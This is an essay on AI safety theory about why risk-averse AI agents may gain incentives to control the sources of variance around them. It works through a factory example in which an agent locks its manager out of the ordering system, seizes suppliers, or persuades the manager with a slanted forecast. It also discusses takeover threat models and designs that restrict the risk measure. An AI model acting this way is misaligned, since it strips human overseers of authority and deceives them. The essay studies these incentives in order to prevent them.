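# Restricting which sources of variance a risk-averse agent may act to reduce

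## Why an agent that dislikes variance may seek control

Risk aversion is a preference for predictable outcomes. A risk-averse investor takes a guaranteed $900 over a coin flip for $2,000, although the flip pays $1,000 on average. Economists use the idea to explain why people buy insurance, and engineers use it to design machines for jobs where a rare failure would do serious harm. More recently, researchers have tried to build it into AI. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that an AI system with bad aims would do less harm if it preferred a small, dependable payment to a gamble on taking over. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained language models to be risk-averse, with more success in some than in others.

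An agent can make its outcomes more predictable by turning down gambles, but it can also do so by controlling sources of variance. A source of variance is anything whose unpredictability makes the agent's outcome unpredictable, such as weather, machine faults or someone's decisions. In a workplace or an economy, these sources are largely other people: customers who change their minds, managers who issue new orders, officials who step in. A system built to be cautious could therefore acquire a reason to manage, restrict or remove the people around it. Several designs try to keep the caution without that reason by restricting which sources of variance the agent may act to reduce. Some of these designs combine known parts, and nobody has yet tested those combinations as a whole.

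### Variance and risk measures

In this literature, an agent is a system that scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. The simplest score is the average outcome, with each possible result weighted by its probability, written E[Y] for an uncertain outcome Y. An agent that scores actions only by this average is risk-neutral.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use a pair of coin flips to show what this misses. One pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference between them, but almost anyone would. The bets differ in variance, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. It is 30.25 for the small bet and about a trillion for the large one.

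Risk aversion in its most general form is a dislike of variance, but Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people dislike variance for different reasons. Some dislike not knowing the odds, while others ignore very unlikely events. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus mostly on the wish to avoid the worst outcomes, which gives a possible loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

A risk measure turns a whole distribution of outcomes into one number and marks it down for spread or for bad tails. Two standard ones are enough for most of what follows. The mean-variance score is

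E[Y] − λ·Var(Y),

where λ (lambda) sets how much average outcome the agent will give up to shed one unit of variance. With λ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome in the worst fraction q of cases, so that with q = 0.25 the agent judges an action by its worst quarter and ignores the rest.

Variance and conditional value at risk (CVaR) can rank the same options differently. Variance treats a windfall as just as bad as an equal shortfall, which is odd if the outcome is money or output. CVaR avoids this defect because it averages only the worst outcomes. The difference matters less for the question of control, because an agent under either measure gains by removing whatever produces the bad cases.

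### Armstrong's widget factory

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that an agent can cause trouble even if its goal is ordinary. He starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system optimising a function of some variables will often push the variables outside that function to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Armstrong imagines an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. It can build them the conventional way, build them efficiently, invent new ways of building them, dominate the world's widget industry, or take over the world and turn everything to widget production. An AI that maximises output without limit would favour the last policy. The more unusual the value the AI is trying to reach, the more it gains from strong control.

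So suppose the designers ask for a perfectly usual value instead. They set a target c, the output that the conventional method yields anyway, and penalise the squared distance from it. The pull towards the extreme policies seems to vanish. In a world with no random events it would. But random events do raise and lower production, and the expected score then comes apart into two terms:

E[−(Y − c)²] = −(E[Y] − c)² − Var(Y).

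The agent can bring the term with the average to zero just by doing its job. It does best by also reducing the variance to zero, which is very unusual for anything in the real world. Armstrong gives the examples of building excess capacity, taking control of its supply chains, and removing any humans who might get in the way. He adds that this could turn out to be most humans, since few nations would tolerate a powerful AI that limited their own power.

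The penalty does not have to be squared. Any score that peaks at the target falls off on both sides, so it bends downwards around the peak, and that bend penalises spread. Other writers had made a similar point with an AI that takes over the world and fills it with cameras to be sure it has made exactly the right number of widgets. Armstrong thought that such scenarios strike some readers as extreme, and his version needs only a manufacturer's everyday wish for reliable deliveries.

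His earlier essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives a different argument against ordinary targets. An agent that is content once its expected output passes a threshold can reach that threshold by turning itself into an unlimited maximiser, since a maximiser would do at least as well. Readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, and the discussion ended largely in disagreement about what "satisficer" means. The variance argument does not depend on that definition, so it is the more robust of the two.

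An agent's dislike of variance gives it a reason to reduce variance but doesn't determine how far it would go, which also depends on the resources control requires and how likely it is to work. For example, building a warehouse and seizing a supplier both lower variance, but an agent that can build the warehouse cheaply may have little left to gain from seizing the supplier.

### Avoiding, insuring and controlling

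A cautious agent can respond to a risk in three ways. It can avoid the gamble, by choosing a steady contract over a volatile one. It can insure, by paying someone else to bear the swings. Or it can control the source, so that the swings no longer happen. Only control changes the thing that was varying. A farmer who dislikes uncertain wheat prices can avoid them by growing something else, insure by selling the harvest in advance at a fixed price, or control them by forming a cartel, which would also affect the neighbours.

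Trained agents split along roughly these lines in an experiment by Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (*Information is Power*, 2021). The agents had no task, only rewards tied to how predictable the world was to them. In one test world, the agent saw a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 grid. Five particles drifted in one room, and the other room was empty. The agent could "tag" a particle within view, which stopped it permanently.

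The agents learned different behavior depending on what the reward measured. The researchers' main objective rewarded the agent for keeping its beliefs about the hidden state of the world concentrated on few possibilities over time, and this agent sought out the particles and froze them. A rival objective from earlier work scored only how surprising the agent's own observations were, and that agent often hid in the empty room, where nothing happened. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them without interfering. The main objective led to similar behavior in other environments. In a shooting game the agent turned around and shot monsters, and in a simulated room it approached a bouncing box and locked it in place.

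This is only suggestive evidence for Armstrong's worry. The researchers wanted agents to gain control and built worlds in which control was easy. The reward depended on the spread of the agent's beliefs about the world, measured by entropy, whereas a risk-averse agent cares about the spread of its own payoff and would have no reason to freeze a particle that did not affect that payoff. There were also no people in the grid. Still, the agents learned to stop things without being rewarded for stopping things as such. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such an agent among living things may learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimates that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more. Several such robots in one place would probably try to disable each other.

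### A factory with a manager

A small numerical case makes the motive easier to measure. An AI agent runs a factory whose daily output is

Y = 100 + W + H.

W is supply noise, which changes output by +10 or −10 as deliveries run long or short. It is environment noise, meaning randomness from physical processes rather than anyone's choices. H is the effect of the manager's orders, which change output by +20 or −20 as the manager raises or cuts production. It is human-caused variance, meaning variance that comes from people's decisions. W and H are independent, and each is equally likely to take its high or low value.

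The agent has four options. Plain means running the factory as it is. Buffer means holding spare stock, which lowers output by 1 unit and halves the effect of supply noise. Lock-out means cutting the manager off from the ordering system, which also lowers output by 1 unit and removes H. Both means using Buffer and Lock-out together, which lowers output by 2 units.

| Action | Output | Average | Variance | Mean-variance score (λ = 0.05) | CVaR (q = 0.25) |
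|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 + W + H | 100 | 500 | 75 | 70 |
| Buffer | 99 + W/2 + H | 99 | 425 | 77.75 | 74 |
| Lock-out | 99 + W | 99 | 100 | 94 | 89 |
| Both | 98 + W/2 | 98 | 25 | 96.75 | 93 |

The variance of W is 10² = 100 and that of H is 20² = 400. W and H are independent, so their variances add. Plain therefore has a variance of 500 and scores 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 75. Lock-out leaves only the supply variance of 100 and scores 99 − 0.05 × 100 = 94. For CVaR, Plain has four equally likely outcomes (130, 110, 90 and 70), so its worst quarter is 70. The worst case under Lock-out is 99 − 10 = 89.

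A risk-neutral agent picks Plain, since every other option reduces output. The two risk-averse agents pick Both, and most of the improvement comes from shutting out the manager. The agent could raise its score by influencing H, which is called having a control incentive over H.

This takes very little risk aversion. Lock-out uses 1 unit of output, so it beats Plain once 400λ exceeds 1, or λ exceeds 0.0025. Buffer removes only 75 units of variance and becomes worthwhile at about λ = 0.0133, more than five times as high. Between these two values, the agent shuts out its manager but does not stock spare parts. Buffer alone is never the best choice. At λ = 0.05, the agent would give up as many as 20 units of output, a fifth of what the factory makes, to prevent the manager's changes. The agent favours Lock-out because people are the larger source of variance here, as they probably are in many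 real organisations.

The 400 comes from the manager cutting production when orders dry up and raising it when a customer needs more. From the firm's side, these swings are production following the manager's instructions, so an agent that removes them also removes the manager's authority over the plant, however much it reduces the variance.

The same arithmetic applies to avoidance and insurance. The agent could avoid the risk by taking a dull contract with a guaranteed output of 80, which would score 80, better than Plain and far worse than Lock-out. For insurance, an outside party could absorb the effect of the manager's orders for a fee of 1, paying the agent 20 units when orders run low and collecting 20 when they run high. The agent's position would then be 99 + W, as under Lock-out, and the score would again be 94. Insurance and Lock-out are equal on both risk measures, even though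 the manager keeps full authority under insurance and loses it under Lock-out. If the fee were 2, the agent would prefer Lock-out.

### When control might fail

The example favours control by assuming that Lock-out always works. Suppose instead that the manager sometimes notices and closes the plant, so that output is zero. If this happens one time in a hundred, the score of Lock-out falls from 94 to about 88, still well above Plain. At one time in twenty, it falls to about 66 and the agent leaves the manager alone. The break-even failure rate is roughly 3.3 per cent. Risk aversion therefore gives the agent its reason to shut the manager out, but it also heavily penalises the risk of a failed attempt.

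Thornley and MacAskill rely on that second effect. They also consider whether a risk-averse AI might attempt takeover to reduce variance. Suppose the AI cares about the number of paperclips in the world and would spend its wages on making some. Doing so would have unpredictable further effects, so cooperating with humans is a gamble on long-run paperclip production, as is a failed rebellion. A successful takeover would shield the AI from many of those effects. Thornley and MacAskill accept this as a point in favour of rebellion but judge it an extremely small one, which slightly higher pay would outweigh. They respond similarly to the idea that an AI might take over to prevent catastrophes. Takeover could push the probability of catastrophes towards zero, but a very risk-averse AI values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing one, and it could probably use its wages to soften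 one somewhat.

Those conclusions concern a choice between a modest payment and a rebellion that may well fail, made by an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose choices do not depend on how much it already owns. In the paper's running example, such an agent prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. This gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid small acts of control that are easy and nearly sure to succeed. If anything, the paper suggests the opposite, since an AI that is too risk-averse would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Revoking a manager's password is closer to stealing the $10 than to conquering the world, and the variance motive seems most likely to matter in cases of that sort.

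### Splitting the variance between supply and people

Any design that treats human-caused variance differently from environment noise needs a way to tell how much of each there is. The standard tool is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|H)] + Var(E[Y|H]).

The bar means "given". Var(Y|H) is the variance that remains when H is fixed, and the first term averages this over the possible values of H. E[Y|H] is the average outcome for a given H, and the second term measures how much that average varies with H.

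In the factory, fixing the manager's orders at either +20 or −20 leaves only supply noise, so Var(Y|H) is 100 in both cases, and so is the first term. The average outcome is 120 when orders are high and 80 when they are low. Each is 20 away from 100, so the second term is 20² = 400. The total variance of 500 is therefore 100 from supply plus 400 from the manager.

The variance splits this cleanly because W and H are independent. Suppose the manager reacted to deliveries, raising production by 20 whenever supplies were high and cutting it by 20 whenever they were low. Output would then be either 130 or 70, with a variance of 900. Conditioning on H would assign all 900 to the manager, and conditioning on W instead would assign all 900 to supply. The law holds either way because it is an identity about probabilities, but it does not show which source caused the variance.

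### Motives from spread and motives from the average

At λ = 0.05, Lock-out improves on Plain by 19 points, and the 19 has two parts. The average falls by 1. The variance falls by 400, which is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20. More generally, the gain from any action that affects the manager is

(change in the average) + λ × (reduction in variance).

A motive from spread is a reason that comes from the second part, and a motive from the average is one that comes from the first. Lock-out is attractive only because of spread. Without the second part, the action is a loss of 1, so the risk-neutral agent never considers it.

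In a fifth action, Persuade, the agent talks the manager into ordering high production every day, perhaps with a slanted forecast of demand. This uses up 1 unit of output, leaving 119 + W. The agent gains 19 points from the higher average and 20 from the lower variance, which falls by the same 400 as before, for a total of 39. A design that stopped the agent from counting human-caused variance would remove the 20 points, but the agent would still mislead the manager to gain the other 19. A risk-neutral agent would do the same.

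Restricting the risk term can therefore remove only the motive that risk aversion added. The agent may still influence people because doing so raises its average payoff, and that motive can be very strong. Forethought opens with a risk-neutral AI that gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. Such an AI ignores variance and values the attempt as highly as owning half the universe for certain, so a bribe to keep it loyal would have to be worth more than half the universe.

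Researchers disagree about how often the aim of raising the average outcome gives an agent reason to seek control. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea and proved that optimal behaviour tends to keep options open, although they note that this does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) is closer to the variance argument. It argues that an idealised agent with unlimited computing power can also seek power because of a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions feasible.

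Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they would favour. He finds several biases, including one towards acts that leave less up to chance. The value of an act with nearly certain consequences depends mostly on how much the agent happens to like one outcome, while the value of an act with many possible consequences averages over likes and dislikes, so it tends to be middling. With three or more options, the near-certain act is therefore more often the best (and more often the worst). This preference for predictability arises without any risk aversion. Gallow doubts that it threatens people, because a future without humans might not be more predictable, and even if it were, a plan to remove them could depend heavily on how they responded, which would leave a great deal up to chance.

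Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent may find power useful but still care about things it would have to sacrifice to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but limited predictive value, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its goals. He argues that the thesis better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

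## Applying the risk measure only to noise in the environment

The factory agent favours lock-out only because its mean-variance score penalises the manager's share of the variance. The most direct fix is to remove that penalty. The agent then remains risk-averse about deliveries and machines but becomes risk-neutral about people's decisions.

To build such an agent, the designers go through the random events in its model of the world and label each one as nature's or a person's. For each thing that people might do, the agent works out the distribution of outcomes that nature's events would produce and applies its risk measure to that distribution. This gives one number for each course of human behaviour. The agent then takes a plain average of these numbers, weighted by how likely people are to behave in each way. The score of an action is

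E_H[ρ(Y|H)],

where ρ (rho) is the risk measure, Y|H is the outcome given people's choices H, and E_H is the average over those choices. This is a split risk measure. Its parts are all familiar, but nobody has yet trained an agent on the whole thing to see whether it limits control.

With the mean-variance score, the formula becomes E[Y] − λ·E[Var(Y|H)], which is the ordinary score without the manager's part of the variance. Under Plain, supply noise has a variance of 100 whatever the manager orders, so the score is 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95. For CVaR with q = 0.25, the worst quarter of outcomes is 110 when orders are high and 70 when they are low, which average 90.

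| Action | Mean-variance, ordinary | Mean-variance, split | CVaR, ordinary | CVaR, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75 | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| Buffer | 77.75 | 97.75 | 74 | 94 |
| Lock-out | 94 | 94 | 89 | 89 |
| Both | 96.75 | 96.75 | 93 | 93 |

Plain and Buffer each gain 20 points, while Lock-out and Both gain nothing because they had already removed the manager's variance. Buffer now wins on both measures. Lock-out trails Plain by exactly the 1 unit it costs, and raising λ does not change that. So the agent stocks spare parts and leaves the manager alone, which is what the designers wanted. (Persuade, the option of talking the manager into permanently high orders, still scores 114, since the split does nothing about motives from the average.)

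### An adversary who may not change people's odds

CVaR has a second definition that makes the restriction easier to picture. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use it to connect caution about bad luck with caution about having the wrong model. They write it for costs. For output, it is

CVaR_q(Y) = the minimum of E[ξY], over weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/q and E[ξ] = 1.

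An imaginary adversary tries to make the agent's average outcome as low as possible. It can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible, multiplying each probability by a weight ξ (xi). No weight may exceed 1/q, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. The agent's score is the lowest average the adversary can achieve.

In the factory, q = 0.25, so the adversary can make an outcome at most four times as likely. Plain has four outcomes, each with probability one quarter. The adversary multiplies the probability of the worst one by four, which makes it certain and gives a score of 70. That outcome requires both a short delivery and a production cut by the manager, so the adversary makes both happen every time. An agent that plans against this adversary will therefore want to remove the manager's influence over production.

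The split measure takes this power from the adversary by adding the condition that E[ξ|H] = 1 for every H. The adversary can still change nature's odds once the manager's orders are fixed, but it must leave the odds of the orders themselves at fifty-fifty. The worst it can then do is make every delivery run short, which gives 110 on half the days and 70 on the other half, for the average of 90 in the table. Locking out the manager doesn't protect the agent from anything this weaker adversary can do.

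### Nested risk measures

An agent that works for more than one day also needs a way to combine risks over time. Planning programs usually start with the last day, find its best action, replace that day with a single value, and then move to the day before. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this method fails for CVaR. The worst quarter of cases for a three-day total does not consist of the worst quarter of cases for each day.

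A nested risk measure makes the backward method work by changing the objective. The agent applies the risk measure to the last day, treats the result as a guaranteed payoff, then applies the measure to the day before, and so on back to the first day.

Nested CVaR makes the agent more pessimistic than CVaR applied once to the total. Suppose supply noise is +10 or −10 on each of three days, independently and with equal probability. The total is −30 with probability 1/8 and −10 with probability 3/8, so the worst quarter of cases is the 1/8 at −30 and another 1/8 at −10, which average −20. The worst quarter of any single day is a short delivery, so nested CVaR counts −10 for each day, for a total of −30.

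Chow and colleagues explain the gap by the adversary's limited budget. They prove that CVaR of a total equals the average under an adversary who changes the odds at every step, provided that the factors by which the probabilities change, multiplied along any path, never exceed 1/q. Making a fair coin certain to land badly doubles the probability of that result, which uses a factor of 2. With a budget of 4, the adversary can ruin two days and must leave the third fair, so the average total is −10 − 10 + 0 = −20. A nested measure gives the adversary a new budget every day. Chow and colleagues describe that version as very conservative, because the worst can happen at each time step. Their own planning method tracks the remaining budget. In this example, q would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 after one ruined day and to 1 after two, and the agent would be risk-neutral from then on.

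Eliminating supply noise for three days is worth 20 units under ordinary CVaR and 30 under nested CVaR, so a nested measure gives the agent a stronger reason to control whatever is labeled "nature".

### Why the order of averaging matters

The split measure is nested, applying a risk measure to nature's events and a plain average to events caused by people. The formula puts the average on the outside and the risk measure on the inside. Swapping the two would generally change the result, but not in the factory, where the effects of supply and orders are independent and add up.

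Suppose that exactly one of two suppliers delivers each day, at random, and that the manager picks a supplier every morning without knowing which it will be. Output is 110 if the manager picks correctly and 90 otherwise. The variance is 100 for either pick, so the split mean-variance score is 95. If the agent instead averages over the manager's picks before applying the risk measure, the average is 100 whichever supplier delivers. The variance is then zero and the score is 100, so the agent would pay nothing for spare stock, even though output is still 90 on half of all days.

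That is a good reason to put people on the outside, but the method fails when people respond to nature. If the manager reacts to deliveries so that output is always either 130 or 70, an agent that knows the orders also knows the deliveries. Var(Y|H) is then zero and Plain scores 100, whereas Buffer scored only 97.75 in the original factory. The agent could therefore raise its score by making sure that the manager reads the delivery report before placing orders. The score would then exclude supply risk because that risk would affect output through the manager's decisions, even though the true variance would rise from 500 to 900.

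Putting nature on the outside closes this loophole but brings back the original problem, because the full variance counts again. Plain scores 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 55 and Lock-out still scores 94, so the agent again prefers to lock the manager out, by 39 points. To avoid both results, the agent would have to calculate as though the manager's orders were set independently of the deliveries, which is not how the manager sets them.

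### DRIMA: two risk levels for a team of agents

The closest thing to a working version comes from research on teams of artificial agents. *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separates the risk that teammates act randomly from the risk that the environment responds randomly. Its method, DRIMA, has a setting for each risk, whereas earlier methods used one setting for both.

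DRIMA is one of a family of methods that learn the whole distribution of future rewards for each action, whereas older methods learned only the average. Designers can then choose which part of the distribution the agent should act on. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which builds on DRIMA, uses the lowest tenth for a risk-averse agent, the top tenth for a risk-seeking one, and a band just below the middle for a neutral one.

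The slides for the original work, *DRIMA* by Son, Kim and colleagues, describe two estimators. The first learns the value of the whole team's joint action and includes the risk level for the environment. The second learns from the first and combines the individual agents' valuations, which include the risk level for teammates. The system can use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts alone on what it can observe.

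These settings alone don't give the split measure, which combines neutrality about people with risk aversion about the environment. In Son and colleagues' example, the agent is instead optimistic about its teammates, because they can adapt helpfully, and closer to risk-neutral about the environment, which doesn't adapt.

A small game in the paper by Oh and colleagues shows why optimism about teammates can help a team that is still learning. Every agent picks one of three actions, and the team earns its highest reward, 8, only if all of them pick the first. But an agent that averages over what the others might do values the first action at −56 and the third at −26, so it picks the third. Agents that used a standard method of random exploration settled at a reward of 5. Agents that judged actions by the upper part of the distribution of outcomes reached 8 more often.

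Optimism would also protect the factory manager. If the agent judged the manager's orders by their best quarter and averaged over supply, Plain would score 120 and Lock-out 99, and the agent would give up as many as 20 units to keep the manager. But it would also gain from anything that made the manager's orders vary more without changing the average, such as a confusing sales report. An agent that was neutral toward variance in the manager's orders would have no motive to do either.

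Son and colleagues tested DRIMA on four maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, including one in which three units face five. In these battles from the video game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Agents took many experimental actions during training in the "explorative" scenarios. The "dilemmatic" scenarios encouraged them to settle for a poor strategy. In the "noisy" scenarios, some teammates acted either randomly or adversarially at test time. Son and colleagues report that DRIMA greatly outperformed earlier methods in the explorative and dilemmatic scenarios and performed robustly with noisy teammates.

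Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022) independently tested DRIMA on a harder set of battles they made for *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+*, training each method three times. In one scenario, eight units had to defend a hill against fifteen. DRIMA won between 96.9 and 100 per cent of test battles, while QMIX, a widely used method without risk levels, won 3.1 per cent in one run and none in the other two. DRIMA won at least 93.8 per cent in all six main scenarios. In the hardest extra scenario, where the enemy had equal forces and kept them together, it won at most 15.6 per cent.

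Kim and colleagues attribute DRIMA's success to efficient exploration. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of using two risk levels, and later results suggest that a team can do well without them. In *RiskQ*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) repeated three kinds of test on the three-against-five map, including one in which a team member acted randomly half the time during testing. Their system, which applies a single risk measure to the team's total reward, did better than DRIMA in all three. They also prove that, under CVaR, DRIMA does not guarantee that the actions that look best to each agent individually combine into the best action for the team.

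All this work aimed to win more battles, and none of it to limit control. The game is also poorly suited to testing for such an effect, because an agent can only move its own unit and attack enemies, so it cannot disarm or confine an unreliable teammate. DRIMA does show that an agent can learn with separate risk levels for the two sources. The StarCraft results do not test whether an agent that is risk-neutral about people would pass up a real chance to restrict them.

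### Risk aversion about partners instead

More recent work separates the same two sources and puts the caution on the other side. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study agents that learn to work with one partner and then fail with another. They make each agent risk-averse about its partners' decisions, where much earlier research had worried mainly about the environment. The agent's score is

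the minimum over p of U(x, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, p₀),

where U is the agent's average payoff, x is its own strategy, p₀ is how its partners actually behave, and p is how an adversary makes them behave. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The adversary thus pays for every departure from the partners' real behaviour, and a larger τ (tau) makes departures cheaper. This is the same valuation that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would use.

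In one example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object to a target. Each robot dislikes effort, so two risk-neutral robots each supply a third of the force needed and the object falls short. As the robots become more wary of each other, both push harder. This also leaves them better off, up to the point where the extra effort outweighs the benefit. Qu and colleagues prove that, for a class of two-player games, enough of this wariness rules out any given degree of free-riding. An agent that relies on its partner has a lot to lose if the partner stops working, so it does more. In their experiments, agents trained this way worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents that had learned to free-ride under a standard method. A small trial with language models gave similar results.

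The split measure loses these benefits, because an agent that only averages over what people might do has no particular reason to prepare for the possibility that a colleague will fail to do their part.

In the factory, however, the reversed measure leads the agent to lock the manager out. When the mean-variance score is applied only to the manager's part of the variance, Plain scores 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 80, Buffer 79, Lock-out 99 and Both 98. In the games that Qu and colleagues analyse, a player can respond to an unreliable partner only by changing its own contribution, so a wary player becomes more diligent. If the same player could take over its partner's job, its wariness would give it a reason to do so.

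### Seizing the suppliers

Suppose the factory agent has one more option, Seize suppliers, which means taking over the firms that deliver to the plant and running them to the agent's own timetable. This lowers output by 2 units and removes W, leaving 98 + H. Its split mean-variance score is 98, because no environment noise remains to penalise, which is higher than Buffer's 97.75. The gap is much larger under split CVaR, where Seize suppliers scores 98 and Buffer scores 94.

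How cautious the agent must be before it seizes the suppliers depends on its other options. If λ is below about 0.0133, the agent runs the plant as it is. Between 0.0133 and 0.04 it holds spare stock (Buffer), and above 0.04 it seizes the suppliers. Without Buffer, seizure would already be worthwhile at λ = 0.02. A cheap and harmless way to handle a risk thus reduces the benefit of controlling its source, but at λ = 0.05 the remaining benefit is still 2.25 units, more than the takeover costs.

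The split has therefore moved the agent's incentive for control from the manager to everything classed as nature. Armstrong's widget maker also took control of its supply chains. An agent that wants a steady supply of electricity, water or computer chips can get it by controlling power stations, rivers or factories, which people already own and live near.

Better labels would not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the supply noise comes entirely from storms along the delivery route, so the label "nature" is accurate. The agent could still gain by taking over the haulage firms and sending their lorries another way. The labels apply to random events, not to the agent's actions, and an action aimed at a purely physical event can still do a lot of harm to people who are in the agent's way.

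### The labelling problem

In practice the labels will seldom be accurate, because most real noise comes from a mix of sources. A delivery may be late because of a storm, a strike, or a dispatcher who served a bigger customer first. Some of the noise may reflect only the agent's ignorance of the schedule, not chance.

How the designers divide the supply variance between nature and people can determine what the agent does. Suppose that storms change output by +8 or −8 and the suppliers' own choices change it by +6 or −6, independently. The total supply variance is still 64 + 36 = 100. If the designers label all of it as nature's, the agent seizes the suppliers. If they label the 36 as human, Buffer leaves a quarter of the storm variance and scores 99 − 0.05 × 16 = 98.2, so the agent leaves the suppliers alone. The break-even point is a storm variance of 80. Mislabeling a fifth of the supply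 variance as nature's can therefore be enough to make the agent seize the suppliers.

Labelling every source of variance as human would be no safer. The risk measure would then apply to nothing, so the agent would be risk-neutral and would keep no spare stock.

Research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to avoid costly accidents as they learn by trial and error, has no agreed way to separate noise in the environment from other sources of risk. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers and found no general definition of risk or of its types. They propose recording several attributes of each risk, including the source of the harmful action, but acknowledge "some subjectivity" about what counts as a risk factor in a given application. Their examples include a self-driving car that crashes intentionally and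 one that crashes because of imprecise controls. If an engineer had decided to save money on the controls, the second crash could fit either category.

A related difficulty is that people's choices can affect the noise in the environment. For example, a machine's bearing fails at random, but it fails more often if a technician skipped the last inspection. The formula can represent this because it applies the risk measure to the fault given the technician's behaviour. However, it also gives the agent a reason to steer people towards choices that reduce this noise.

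### Disasters caused by human error

An agent that only averages over what people do will also give too little weight to their mistakes. Suppose an operator enters a wrong setting on one day in a hundred and ruins 90 units of output. The agent can fit an interlock, a device that blocks wrong settings, for 1 unit a day. The average loss is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 units a day. Because the error is human, the split measure counts only this average, which is less than 1 unit, so the agent does not fit the interlock.

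If the error were ten times rarer and ten times worse, so that on one day in a thousand it started a fire that caused a loss of 900 units, the average loss would still be 0.9 and the agent would still do nothing. An agent with the ordinary mean-variance score would give up as much as about 4.9 units a day to prevent the smaller accident and about 41 to prevent the fire. Designers usually want a risk-averse agent because of accidents like the fire, and human error contributes to many real accidents of that kind.

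The designers could try to fix this by attributing slips to nature and labeling only deliberate choices as human. The distinction has some appeal because the operator does not decide to slip, but it would give the agent a control incentive over the operator. If the agent could replace the operator with a machine for 1 unit, it would value that exactly as highly as the interlock, which leaves the operator in the job.

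A less drastic alternative is to give human-caused variance a small weight of its own:

E[Y] − λ_W·E[Var(Y|H)] − λ_H·Var(E[Y|H]).

Setting λ_H to zero gives the split measure, and setting it equal to λ_W gives the ordinary score. At some values in between, the agent might guard against human error without shutting anyone out, as it does in the factory example. There, it fits the interlock against the fire once λ_H exceeds about 0.00012 and against the smaller accident above about 0.00125, but it locks out the manager only above 0.0025.

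The range, however, depends on Lock-out reducing output by a whole unit. If it reduces output by 0.1, the agent locks out the manager once λ_H exceeds 0.00025, well below the value at which it guards against the smaller accident. Changing a password reduces output even less. If the reduction is 0.01, the agent locks out its manager at a lower λ_H than it needs to guard against the fire.

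## Scoring the agent as if people's behaviour were fixed

An agent that gives no weight to human-caused variance can still gain by steering people towards choices that reduce variance from other sources. Suppose the factory manager buys from one of two suppliers each day, picking each with equal probability. With the first, output is 120 or 80, equally often, so the variance is 400. With the second, output is always 100. The split risk measure penalises only the variance that remains after people have chosen, so the first supplier scores 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 80 and the second scores 100, for an average of 90. If the agent gives up 1 unit of output to persuade the manager to always use the second supplier, the score rises to 99.

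Splitting the risk measure does not weaken this motive. Both suppliers give the same average output, so the manager's choice adds nothing to the human-caused part of the variance, and the full variance of 200 counts as supply noise. The ordinary mean-variance score also rises from 90 to 99.

The agent loses its motive to persuade the manager if it calculates as though persuasion would not change which supplier the manager picks. It then scores persuasion with the manager still choosing each supplier half the time. The average falls to 99, the variance stays at 200, and the score is 89, which is less than the 90 for leaving the manager alone. The agent still knows that one supplier is noisy and can still hold spare stock against it.

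### Finding control incentives in a diagram

Researchers look for such motives with causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for the utility it tries to maximise, and the rest for everything else in its environment. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

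*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) used these diagrams to separate the variables an agent has an incentive to control from those it has an incentive to respond to. An agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to that variable and on to its utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) showed that this test is sound and complete, so whenever such a chain exists, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive.

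In a particular case, the agent has a control incentive over a variable if its best action would score differently were that variable alone to go back to what it would have been under a different action. In the supplier example, the best action is persuasion, which scores 99. Persuasion would score 89 if the manager's choice alone went back to an even split, so the agent has a control incentive over that choice.

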